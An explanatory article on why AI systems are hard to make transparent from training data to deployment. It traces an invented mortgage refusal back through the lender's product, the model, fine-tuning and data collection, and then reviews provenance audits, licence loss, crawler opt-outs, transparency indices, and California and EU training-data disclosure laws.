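# Why it is hard to make an AI system transparent from training data to deployment

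## What would it mean for an AI system to be transparent from end to end?

Transparency in artificial intelligence (AI) means that people can find out how an AI system was made, how it works and what others do with its outputs. The principle dates back to the rise of automated credit scoring in the 1970s. Nicholas Diakopoulos and Michael Koliska coined the phrase "algorithmic transparency" in 2016 in work on the algorithms that shape digital news.

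End-to-end transparency is a more demanding form of transparency. It is the ability to trace and check a system's behaviour through every stage, from the collection of data to the decision that affects someone. Its opposite is opacity, a lack of knowledge about how the system behaves, whatever the cause.

The stages matter because an AI system is more than a model. A model is the trained part, a very large mathematical function that turns an input into an output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence for policymakers, gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares the model to an engine, which can't go anywhere without a chassis, wheels and steering. This comparison leaves out the people involved.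 An AI system that helps to decide who gets a loan is a *socio-technical system*, which means a technology together with the people, organisations and rules that shape how it works and what it does.

### One loan application, followed backwards

In an invented case, Ana applies to a bank for a mortgage and the bank turns her down. The bank uses an AI product that reads applications and recommends a decision. A software company sells the product, and built it on a language model (a neural network that generates text) from a third company. Such arrangements are fairly common. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 38% of mortgage lenders had adopted AI in 2024, and that 63% of those relied on outside suppliers.

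Finally, a loan officer confirmed the refusal. The officer may have read the file closely or clicked the recommendation through in ten seconds, but Ana gets the same letter either way. US law entitles her to a notice of the "principal reasons". In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) read the rules as requiring reasons that reflect the real basis of the model's decision. Researchers call this property *faithfulness*, meaning how closely an explanation matches the process that produced the output.

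The bank and the software company are both *deployers*, organisations that put a model or a product built on it to use. Together they decided which of Ana's details reach the model behind the officer's screen, where the line between approval and refusal falls, and what instructions the model receives first. Users seldom see these instructions, which are called the *system prompt*. A second model may write the letter. In an example from *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a refusal from another model's prediction and its *feature attributions*, which are scores for how much each input contributed to one output. The letter gave the applicant's credit risk as 70%, against a limit of 25%, and the length of the loan as the factor that counted most. It matched the scores perfectly, but an applicant would not learn from it who chose the 25% limit or why.

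Next comes the model. A neural network consists of layers of small calculating units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by *weights*, adds up the results and passes a number on. Nobody writes the weights by hand. The *developer*, meaning the organisation that trains the model, runs an algorithm that corrects them against examples. A toy model with two weights is enough to show the procedure:

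score = w₁ × income + w₂ × debt

Let w₁ be 0.5 and w₂ be −0.5. A past borrower with an income of 4 and a debt of 3 (in tens of thousands) scores 0.5. That borrower repaid, so the right answer was 1, and the score was 0.5 too low. The algorithm changes each weight in proportion to the error and to that weight's input. With a step size of 0.01, w₁ rises by 0.01 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.02, to 0.52, and w₂ rises by 0.01 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.015, to −0.485. The same borrower now scores 0.625, which is closer to 1, and the algorithm goes on to the next example. In a real network, the algorithm passes the correction back through many layers, and the largest models have about a trillion weights.

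The number 0.52 contains no record of this borrower, and many other sequences of borrowers would have led to the same value. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem on a larger scale in language models, whose weights do not link back to the training data.

The model in Ana's case went through at least two rounds of training. The later round, *fine-tuning*, shapes particular behaviour. The software company might have used old underwriting files for it, or the developer might have rewarded answers that human raters preferred. The first and broadest round, *pretraining*, adjusts a language model to predict the next piece of text across a very large dataset. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Any associations the model has with a neighbourhood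 probably formed during pretraining, from text that mostly had nothing to do with lending.

Developers and hired data workers collect that text, strip out duplicates and filter what they consider harmful or useless. FineWeb, a public dataset of web text, holds up to 15 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), which take up 44 terabytes. *Data provenance* is the record of where data came from, who made it, on what terms and how it changed.

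The organisations that decided to have such a system are at the far end. The bank may have wanted fewer defaults, faster answers or a smaller staff, and a model that serves one of these aims can serve another badly. Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025), in *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, write about public services, where the purpose of an algorithm, the contract terms on data and the plans for checking its results are often obscure. A bank has equivalents, which do not appear in the model's weights.

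Ana, an engineer who has to repair the product and a regulator who has to judge it would ask different things along the way.

| Stage | Applicant | Engineer | Regulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff decision | Did a person read my file, and can that person change the result? | How often do officers override the recommendation? | Who is responsible, and are the stated reasons the real ones? |
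| Lender's product | Which facts about me went in, and would a different figure have changed the answer? | What were the exact input, system prompt, threshold and software version? | Did the lender test the whole product or only trust the supplier? |
| Model | Does it work for people like me? | Which internal calculation produced this output? | What error rates did tests find, and for whom? |
| Fine-tuning | Did old, unfair refusals serve as examples? | Which examples or ratings changed the behaviour? | Who did it, and did anyone repeat the tests afterwards? |
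| Pretraining | What did the model absorb about my neighbourhood? | Which data went in, in what proportions and with what settings? | Which company did it, and what did it document? |
| Data collection | Is my own data in there, and who allowed that? | What did the filters remove? | Did the collector have the right to use the data? |
| Choice of goal | Why does the bank use this at all? | What counts as a good recommendation? | Is the purpose lawful, and who approved it? |

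The last column changes when the law changes. According to a briefing by the law firm Husch Blackwell, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau now takes the position that the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorise liability for *disparate impact*, where a practice that looks neutral harms one group more than others. The Bureau's rule took effect on 21 July 2026. A federal examiner who applies it has less reason to ask for refusal rates by group, but the engineer needs them as much as before.

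### Five words that people confuse

*Transparency* is the broadest of the terms. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) divides it into upstream matters (data, computing resources and labour), the model itself, and downstream matters such as labels on AI output and effects on society. Its survey found that end-users are worse served than the people who build AI products. Availability alone does not make information useful. Murray-Rust and colleagues draw on older research on government to distinguish openness, where an organisation publishes its documents, from effective transparency, where the audience can understand and use them.

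*Interpretability* is a narrower term for the study of how a model's internal computation produces its outputs, and it doesn't cover the bank's contracts or staff. An *explanation* is an account, for a particular person, of why the system produced a particular output. *Traceability* is the ability to follow links from an output back to the data and records behind it. *Accountability* means that someone has to answer for the decision and that someone else has the power to make them put it right.

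Disclosing how an AI system works does not necessarily explain its decisions to the people affected. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a phone contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) sets out that the customer must be able to understand which personal data were used in the decision and how. It could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, because it is not a concise and intelligible explanation.

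### Four reasons why the knowledge is missing

Jenna Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguished three forms of opacity in systems such as spam filters and credit scoring.

One is deliberate secrecy by companies or states. Ana's software supplier may regard its prompt and threshold as trade secrets, but the law can limit such secrecy. In the Austrian case, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company that claims trade secrecy must show the material to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

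Another is a lack of technical literacy. Ana could have the complete source code and learn nothing from it. She needs training or, more realistically, an expert who works on her behalf.

The opacity that most concerns researchers comes from how machine learning algorithms work and the scale they need to be useful. Disclosing a system to skilled people does not remove this opacity, because an engineer with full access to a trillion weights sees only numbers like 0.52, none of them labelled "income" or "neighbourhood".

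Burrell's list needs a fourth entry for records that nobody kept. From outside, a missing record looks like secrecy, because the question goes unanswered either way. But a court can only order a company to hand over a file that exists, and the loan officer's ten seconds of thought, for example, were never recorded in any database. Sidhpurwala and colleagues note that documentation is incomplete for over half the repositories on the Hugging Face Hub, a site where developers share models. Developers can describe a model, its tests and its limits in a *model card* or *system card*, but only if somebody noted the facts at the time. Hohensinner and colleagues point out that data sources also change through editing and that earlier versions may become inaccessible.

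### Seeing a system and governing it

In *Seeing without knowing*, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford (2018) argue that people might be unable to control an AI system even if they could see every part of it. They write that calls for transparency assume that observation leads to insight, insight to knowledge, and knowledge to the ability to govern. They describe ten ways this reasoning can fail.

Some obstacles to transparency have to do with understanding. When Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas, the engineers had total access to the design but could not say precisely where the fault lay. An AI system also keeps changing, so its full code and training data show it only at one moment. Power is another obstacle, because publicity works only on organisations that fear embarrassment, and some do not. An organisation can also release so many documents that nobody finds the one that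 matters. And disclosure leaves individuals to read the material, judge what it means and act on it.

Ananny and Crawford would rather people look at how a system's code, data, staff and institutions act on one another than look inside any one part. Ana, for example, could learn exactly how her score came about and still have no appeal, no other lender to go to, and no regulator with time for her, so her knowledge would put no pressure on the lender that refused her. *Transparent to whom?* similarly concludes that nobody can hold an algorithm to account unless people read the organisation's disclosures critically.

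This is a strong argument against relying on disclosure alone, but it gives little reason to oppose disclosure itself. A regulator has to be able to see the 25% threshold to object to it. Ananny and Crawford themselves accept that access to code may be necessary.

### Why knowledge of one stage does not supply the next

Each stage in Ana's case adds something new to what it receives. Fine-tuning adds examples to a pretrained model, the product adds a prompt and a threshold, and the officer is supposed to add judgement but may not. So a correct account of one stage is not enough to explain the next.

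Agarwal and colleagues ran an experiment similar to Ana's situation. They took real US mortgage applications that lenders had refused and gave language models two versions of each. The applicant's income, debts and loan were identical in both. The versions differed only in the neighbourhood's share of minority residents and its relative income, which the researchers matched closely. They built 8,373 pairs and tested four models.

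Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model, refused 54.7% of applications from mostly Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York and 34.0% of the same applications when they were placed in mostly white ones. A version of Llama 3.1 fine-tuned for finance refused 50.4% and 37.3%. Someone who had audited only the general model would have correctly guessed the direction of the gap in the finance model but overestimated its size, at about 21 percentage points instead of 13.

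Changing the prompt also affected the results, even with the weights unchanged. The researchers tried adding a request for fair decisions and an instruction to ignore the neighbourhood. These additions did not reliably shrink the gaps and sometimes widened them, so a bank cannot tell what its product does by reading its own instructions. Mistral-7B showed almost no gap in refusals, but when it refused both versions of an application, it gave significantly more reasons for refusing the minority-neighbourhood version in 12 of the 15 combinations of state and ethnic group, which an audit of approval rates would have missed.

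These figures are a poor guide to what would happen at an actual bank. The models are small, lenders had already turned down every application, and the prompt stated the minority share, which a cautious lender would avoid. But fine-tuning and the prompt both affected the result, and that finding does not depend on the exact percentages.

Working backwards is no easier, because the experiment shows that the neighbourhood figures changed the output but not whether the association came from pretraining text, fine-tuning or both. Even with a full set of documents for all seven stages, Ana would still have to establish that the model, prompt and threshold they describe were the ones the bank used on the day it read her application.

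## Why is it hard to say where training data came from?

A developer can lack a full record of its own training data even when it isn't trying to hide anything. Most of a corpus, the text a model learns from, is writing that strangers published for other purposes. Programs collect this writing in bulk and clean it in steps, each of which discards information. Developers have had little reason to keep details such as an author's name or a copyright line, because they do little to help a model predict the next word.

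An invented newspaper article can illustrate what information about training data gets lost. A reporter wrote it in 2018 about house prices in Ana's neighbourhood. The paper published it with the reporter's name, a photograph and the words "all rights reserved", and corrected one figure a week later. About forty other websites copied it. The model behind the bank's product could have picked up its associations with Ana's address from articles like this.

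### From web page to training corpus

Collection starts with a crawler, a program that fetches a page, follows the links on it and fetches those pages too. Many developers begin with Common Crawl, a public archive that has stored hundreds of billions of pages since 2008. It records each page's address and the date of the visit, but it saves the page only as it stood on that date. If the crawler visited before a wrong house price was corrected, the archived copy has the wrong price. The larger companies also run their own crawlers. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, notes that outsiders don't know how these crawlers find new pages or which pages they fetch first. Such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language pages from institutions.

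A saved web page contains code, menus and advertisements, and extraction software keeps the block most likely to be the main text. It cuts the edges of the page, where the reporter's name, the copyright line and any correction notice tend to be. It also removes photographs and their credits. PDFs are harder to extract text from, because the file stores where the letters sit on the page but often not the order in which to read them. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes converting academic PDFs to plain text with software called olmOCR for a family of language models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Any such converter can garble a formula or run two columns together, and a reader of the corpus can't tell these mistakes from the author's own.

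The texts then go through filters. A language filter estimates how likely a text is to be in English, for example, and drops it if the score is too low. Quality filters drop texts that are very short, full of symbols, or scored badly by a small model trained on examples of good writing. The rejected pages take up storage and have no further use in training, so a developer may well delete them. After that, nobody can tell whether a filter dropped another paper's article about the same street because it quoted residents in Spanish, even though such losses change whose writing the model learns from.

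Developers also remove near-duplicates. A common method cuts each text into overlapping runs of, say, five words and compares the two sets of runs:

similarity = runs in both texts ÷ runs in either text

Suppose the article has 500 different runs, a copy on a news aggregator has 520 because of an added introduction, and the two share 480. Together they contain 500 + 520 − 480 = 540 runs, so the similarity is 480 ÷ 540, or about 0.89. With a cut-off of 0.8, the program treats them as the same text and deletes one. With billions of pages, comparing every pair would take too long, so the program estimates the similarity from short fingerprints. Which copy survives can depend on something arbitrary, such as the order of the files. If the aggregator's copy survives, the corpus gives the aggregator's address for the reporter's article. The corpus also no longer shows that forty sites carried the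 article, unless the developer saved a count.

Then the developer decides how much of each source to use. Ettinger and colleagues distinguish the *pool*, about 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text, from the *mix*, about 5.9 trillion tokens drawn from it for pretraining. The mix is about a third smaller than the pool and repeats some of the better text, so at least a third of the pool was not used to train the model. Pretraining of the larger Olmo 3 model also ended at 5.5 trillion tokens, before using the whole mix. A list of everything the developer had collected would therefore include many documents that played no part in training.

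Text from publishers and users comes with more records, but a contract with a newspaper would not show whether its freelance writers had agreed to the deal. When a user pastes a doctor's letter into a chatbot, the company's log identifies only the user, not the doctor who wrote it. California and the European Union now require developers to publish summaries of their training data, but Orr finds that the make-up of licensed, labelled and user data remains practically undisclosed.

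Even careful documentation can mislead. People build datasets by trial and error, but Orr argues that the documentation later presents the work as a clean, linear sequence. A reader would not learn, for example, that a quality cut-off was a close decision or that someone had argued for a different one.

### Illegal images in LAION-5B

A developer could record every step of building a dataset and still not know what it contains. LAION-5B, which the German non-profit LAION released in 2022, is a list of 5.85 billion web links to images, with captions. Programs assembled it from Common Crawl and kept a pair if a model scored the caption as a good match for the image. At one second per image, a person would need about 185 years to look through them all. OECD's *From scraping to ethical sharing* (2026) cites LAION-5B as a widely used dataset that relies on scraping, frequently without explicit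 consent or payment.

In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 entries in LAION's dataset that he suspected led to child sexual abuse material. Outside organisations confirmed about a thousand of them. Thiel started with images that LAION's classifier rated as probably unsafe and compared their digital fingerprints with databases of known abuse images. The true number was probably higher, because this method misses most abuse images that aren't in those databases and he couldn't check dead links.

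LAION withdrew the dataset and in 2024 published a version without 2,236 suspect links. By then developers had trained image generators, including Stable Diffusion, on parts of the original, and deleting links does not change a trained model's weights. Thiel could search LAION-5B only because LAION had published it. A company's secret image collection could have the same problem, and no outsider could find it.

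### Licences that get lost in copying

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of machine learning researchers and lawyers, has studied what people don't know about the terms for using a dataset. Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, audited 44 popular collections of fine-tuning data, which contain 1,858 datasets. Annotators searched each dataset's own paper or repository for a licence its creators had given it, then compared what they found with the licence shown on three websites where developers find datasets.

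| | GitHub | Hugging Face | Papers with Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No licence listed | 72% | 69% | 70% |
| Listing too permissive | 29% | 27% | 16% |
| Listing matches the audit | 43% | 35% | 54% |

The annotators failed to find a licence for only about 31% of the datasets, so much of the missing information existed but had not been kept with the data. The rows overlap because a blank entry also counts as too permissive if the authors had set limits. The practical risk is clearer in the 432 datasets that authors had restricted to non-commercial or academic use. Hugging Face listed 122 of these as open to commercial use and showed no licence for another 217. Mahari and colleagues suggest that uploaders often mistook a licence for the accompanying code for a licence for the data.

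Even a correct listing would not settle who holds the rights. The audit relied on what dataset authors stated, and many of them had compiled other people's text and may have granted rights they never held. Collections also tend to cite the papers behind their datasets and omit the original sources. Volunteers scanned about 500 papers to find those sources, but for 7% of the datasets they could trace the text only to an undisclosed scrape of the web. The initiative has since extended its audit to nearly 4,000 datasets of text, speech and video.

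### Permission changes after the crawl

Web pages rarely come with a licence for AI training. The closest thing to a statement of permission is usually a file called robots.txt, where a site's owner lists what crawlers should leave alone. The file has no legal force, although the major search engines respect it. Terms of service can set more specific limits, but most crawlers ignore them.

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), the initiative's second large audit, tracked both kinds of rule on about 14,000 web domains behind three public corpora, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. One sample contained the roughly 3,950 domains that contributed the most text, and the other contained 10,000 domains chosen at random from those in all three corpora. The team used the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to collect monthly copies of the rules from January 2016 to April 2024.

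In mid-2023, about 1% of the text in the three corpora came from sites that fully barred at least one major AI developer or web archive. By April 2024, the share was 5–7%. Among the largest domains, the share rose from under 3% to 20–33% within a year. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4, and these terms often conflicted with the same site's robots.txt.

Owners of the largest domains in C4 barred OpenAI's crawlers from 25.9% of those domains' text, but Meta's from only 4.1%. An owner who wants to bar AI companies but not search engines has to list the AI crawlers by name, and many owners probably knew only the famous ones, so the gap seems unlikely to reflect greater trust in Meta.

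Site owners' restrictions on AI crawlers are difficult to apply to an existing corpus, because the pages may have been copied before the restrictions were added. Common Crawl copied the pages in C4 in April 2019, four years before some site owners barred AI crawlers in 2023. Longpre and colleagues do not claim that owners consented by not barring crawlers earlier. That would be a strange inference, since few site owners in 2019 could have expected anyone to train a chatbot on their pages.

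### Models made from other models

Developers also train new models on *synthetic data*, which is text written by existing models, such as maths solutions or chat answers. In the licence audit, 45.5% of the datasets restricted to non-commercial or academic use were synthetic, compared with about 13% of those open to commercial use. OpenAI's terms forbade using its models' output to develop competing models, and Mahari and colleagues counted this as a non-commercial restriction. They cite WizardCoder, which its developers trained on such output and then licensed for commercial use.

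Hohensinner and colleagues warn that synthetic data adds a second layer of unknown sources. Suppose one model learned from the newspaper article and later wrote a paragraph about house prices, which became training data for another model. The second developer might have the first model's name, the prompt and the date, but no record linking the paragraph to the newspaper. Biases can also pass from the first model to the second this way, as can proprietary text that the first developer included by accident, and even traits that leave no visible sign in the text.

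Developers also reuse weights directly. They fine-tune someone else's model, *quantise* it (store its weights less precisely so that it needs less memory) or *merge* it with others, often by averaging the weights. If a weight is 0.5 in one model and 0.7 in another, the merged weight is 0.6, which is also the average of 0.4 and 0.8.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped these family relations among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 descendants, in a tree of five generations. Model cards, the documentation published with models, grew shorter and relied more on templates from parent to child, and a third of all models had no card. Licences tended to shift from restrictive to permissive, sometimes in conflict with the original model's terms.

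Such trees depend on what uploaders declare. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) studied 317,133 language models in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* and found that the uploaders of more than half had not stated how the model was derived from its parent. The team trained classifiers to fill the gaps from each model's tags and its configuration file, which lists the settings needed to load the model. This raised the number of chains they could follow from 31,795 to 131,788. They also filled in missing licences, and 36.8% of the resulting licence patterns contained a conflict, most often a step from non-commercial to commercial terms. The recovered entries are predictions, so an auditor could use them to decide where to look but not as proof of a breach. A configuration file may suggest that a model was fine-tuned, but it does not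 list the examples used.

The original model that others are built from is often undocumented too. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that models with available training data fell from 79.3% of Hugging Face downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Most people who build on a downloaded model now start from one whose training data they cannot inspect.

### What a fully open release records

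The best records come from *fully open* models, whose developers publish the training data and code as well as the weights. Ai2's *Olmo 3* announcement also describes Stanford's Marin and the Swiss model Apertus as fully open. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues released the pretraining pool and mix, the code that processed them, the fine-tuning examples, the training logs and the *checkpoints*, which are copies of the model saved during training. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* describes five smaller models released on 30 November 2026 with their data, code and 1,707 checkpoints.

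With such a release, outsiders can see that web pages make up 76% of Olmo 3's pretraining mix, scientific PDFs 14% and code 7%. They can also search for the causes of a behaviour, and Ai2 has published accounts of two outside teams that did so. In September 2026 Ai2 reported that the company Goodfire had traced unwanted behaviour to individual fine-tuning examples. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes a search through training text which found that social reasoning owed a lot to writing with plenty of dialogue. Ai2 has an interest in promoting its own models, but nobody could have attempted either project on a model with secret data.

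The record still has gaps. *SwaFlow* (2026) describes how an outside team trained new models on the Olmo 3 pretraining mix. Repeated passages in the web portion were marked for removal, but the team found no statement of how to apply the marks. It left the passages in, so its corpus differs from the one used to train the Olmo models. The marked passages make up 1.63% of the text but appear in 14.3% of the documents. Another gap comes from the synthetic reasoning examples in Olmo 3's fine-tuning data, which can't be traced further back if the model that wrote them has secret training data.

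Some facts about training data are already missing when a developer collects it. Ai2 can publish the text of a newspaper article and the address where a crawler found it, but nobody can establish from these who wrote the article, whether the site had the right to print it, or whether the reporter would have agreed to its use in training. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that querying a model also cannot reveal whether people gave consent, or whether a company told the truth about what it paid its data workers. They suggest that such statements may only get checked if the people involved complain. To complain, the reporter would first have to find her article, which might be listed under an aggregator's address and without her name. In Olmo 3's data, she could at least search for a sentence she remembers writing.

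## What do developers disclose about training data, and what does the law require?

Most commercial developers publish descriptions of their training data rather than the data itself. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed a standard form for such descriptions, the *datasheet*, in which the people who build a dataset answer set questions about why they built it, what it contains and how they collected it. A year later Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the *model card*, which includes a model's test results for different groups of people. Both forms were voluntary, and many developers did not fill them in. The European Union has required a public description of training data since August 2025, and California since January 2026.

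### A fall in transparency scores

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best-known measure of what companies disclose voluntarily. A *foundation model* is a model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, 20 of which concern training data. One indicator is whether the company discloses its five main sources for each way it acquires data, such as licensing it or paying people to write it.

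The companies averaged 40.69 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest mark in the index's three editions, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Seven companies in the middle, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, averaged 36. Training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about.

The index's drop from 58 to 40.69 does not show that companies' behaviour changed by that much, because Wan and colleagues rewrote many of the indicators for 2025 and added companies they had never scored before, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. In 2024 every company submitted its own report, but in 2025 six did not, and the team searched for their disclosures itself. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, so some of the drop may come from the change in who prepared them.

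Comparing only the companies that the team scored in both years removes one of these problems. Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Meta and Mistral account for 66 of the 93 points lost, so the decline looks more like a change at two companies than across the industry. The clearest evidence of a retreat, which doesn't depend on the scoring, is that AI21 Labs disclosed the computation, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

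Companies that let people download their model weights may still disclose little else about their models. IBM and AI21 Labs scored an average of 81 on transparency, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose downloadable models are far more influential, averaged 30. The top three companies all sell mainly to other businesses, which probably helps because these customers, unlike people who open a chatbot, can ask for documents before signing a contract.

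### What the two laws ask for

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), now *Civil Code section 3111*, applies to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. It requires a developer to post documentation on its website before making such a system available to Californians, whether free or paid. The requirement also applies to systems released since 1 January 2022.

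The documentation must include a "high-level summary" of the datasets that covers twelve topics. *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reprints the list. Developers must give the sources or owners of the datasets, explain how the data serves the system's purpose, and state the number and types of data points. They must also state whether the data includes material under copyright, trademark or patent, whether they bought or licensed the data, and whether it includes personal information or aggregate consumer information. The last four topics are cleaning and other processing, the period of collection, the date of first use, and synthetic data.

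AB 2013 contains no penalties of its own. The newsletter article *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the state would probably enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law. AB 2013's definition of a developer includes anyone who substantially modifies a system, for example by fine-tuning it. The law firm Goodwin (2026) therefore advises companies that adapt someone else's model to check whether the law covers them. The software company in Ana's case might qualify as a developer, although a tool that only loan officers can use may not count as publicly available.

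Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires developers of *general-purpose* models, roughly the same thing as foundation models, to provide "a sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training. Unlike AB 2013, the Act gives a reason for its requirement, which is to help people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, exercise and enforce their rights.

European developers and foreign ones that sell in the EU fill in the same form. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes this form as a "common minimal baseline". The form is six pages long and has three parts. In the first, developers give the model's name and the size and type of its training data. In the second, they describe their sources: public datasets, private datasets, crawled websites, user data, synthetic data and anything else.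 In the third, they explain how they respected opt-outs from copyright holders and removed illegal content.

The duty began on 2 August 2025 for new models, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. The Commission could not penalise anyone in the first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when those powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

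### OpenAI's answers to the same questions

OpenAI has published training data summaries under both laws. Its California document, *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, covers all its systems in five short paragraphs. Its EU document, *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), is seven pages long.

| | California, all systems | EU, GPT-6 Astra |
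| --- | --- | --- |
| Size | Trillions of tokens | Over 10 trillion tokens of text, 1 billion images, and 1 million hours each of audio and video |
| Public datasets | None named | Common Crawl, and others by type |
| Crawled websites | Not mentioned | Kinds of site, but no addresses |
| Partners | Mentioned, none named | Mentioned, none named |
| User data | Used, with an opt-out | Used, from products such as ChatGPT and Codex, with an opt-out |
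| Synthetic data | Used | Used, from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and other models that OpenAI does not name |
| Dates | Collection from about 2018, still going on | Crawled data from about March 2013 to May 2026 |

OpenAI disclosed more on the EU form, mainly because the form has a separate box for each question. Readers can spot an empty or evasive box more easily than a missing sentence in five paragraphs of prose. For example, one question is whether the developer has signed commercial licences with rights holders. Instead of "yes" or "no", OpenAI ticked "other" and wrote about "broad partnerships". Its deals with news organisations are publicly known, however. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025) reports that an OpenAI lawyer cited the company's contract with the Associated Press to legislators.

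Some of the answers look precise but give little information. The middle size band for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a factor of ten thousand. Olmo 3's pretraining mix, at 5.9 trillion tokens, would fall in the same band as a dataset that fits on a memory stick. The dates are also puzzling, because OpenAI was founded in December 2015 and cannot have crawled anything in March 2013. OpenAI may have given the dates on which someone else archived the pages, in which case both documents could be accurate, but it doesn't explain the dates.

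Other developers have been no more specific. xAI's California disclosure, as Popular AI describes it, names broad groups such as public internet data and third-party material. Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, points to headings and bulleted lists typical of Anthropic's own chatbot and concludes that the company isn't taking the law seriously. A chatbot-written text can still be accurate, so the style is weak evidence about the content. More worryingly, Goodwin observes that many smaller developers had been waiting to see what OpenAI and Anthropic would publish, and will probably copy their approach.

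A single summary can also cover many models. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers the whole Gemini 3 Pro family, and OpenAI applies its GPT-6 Astra summary to all later releases in that model's life cycle. If a new release behaves differently, outsiders can't tell from either summary whether the training data changed.

### From five summaries to eighty

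In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for every EU summary published by 12 January 2026, more than five months after the duty to publish them began. They found five, none from a major developer, although several major developers had released new models by then. They built a scoring method with 242 checks and applied it to all five.

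The checks cover six qualities. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up a transparency score. Accessibility and comprehension make up a usefulness score, which measures whether a reader could act on what the document contains. The section on crawled websites has 46 checks and the one on user data has 14. Each section is scored separately, so a photographer can look at the scores for crawled websites and a privacy lawyer at those for user data. Blankvoort and colleagues designed the checks with two imaginary developers in mind, one who makes a conscientious effort and one who leaves boxes empty or fills them with vague text.

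Such a method catches evasion much better than falsehood, because a reader can see from the document alone that an answer is missing but needs outside evidence to check whether a given answer is true.

The threat of fines seems to have had an effect. OpenAI dated its GPT-5.5 summary 29 July 2026 and its GPT-5.2 summary 30 July, three days before the Commission could start imposing fines. The AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin research group to which Blankvoort and Pandit belong, published *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* on the first day fines were possible. The group's later *GPAI Training Transparency* page counts 80 summaries and mentions a report that the Commission's AI Office is investigating compliance.

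The number of summaries grew faster than their detail. Developers are supposed to list on the form the most relevant domain names that their crawlers visited. On enforcement day, AI Accountability Lab found that no developer had named the specific sites. In 2025 the discussion site Reddit sued Anthropic for allegedly scraping its users' comments, and Anthropic disclosed nothing in its summary about which domains it had scraped. Some developers, including Mistral, also left out the crawler names that site owners need for their robots.txt files.

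Naming a dataset doesn't always identify the training data either. Common Crawl adds new crawls periodically, and OpenAI does not specify which ones it used for GPT-6 Astra. Even with the right crawls, an outsider would not know which pages OpenAI kept after filtering.

### Could an author find out whether a developer used her book?

Suppose an author published a novel in 2015 and wants to know whether OpenAI used it to train GPT-6 Astra. If the novel has 100,000 words, it is roughly 130,000 tokens long, or about one part in 77 million of a 10-trillion-token dataset. No summary of readable length could list every work of that size. OpenAI's EU summary does not contain the word "book".

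Shen and colleagues distinguish levels of disclosure, which help specify what she would need. The lowest level, 1a, covers the dataset's size, its types of source and whether it contains copyrighted material. She would learn that the data may include copyrighted works, which is true of almost any large collection of text, but not whether it includes hers. Level 1b covers how the developer got the data, including vendors, licences and contracts. This could help if her publisher had sold a licence, or if the developer named a pirate library that she could search for her title.

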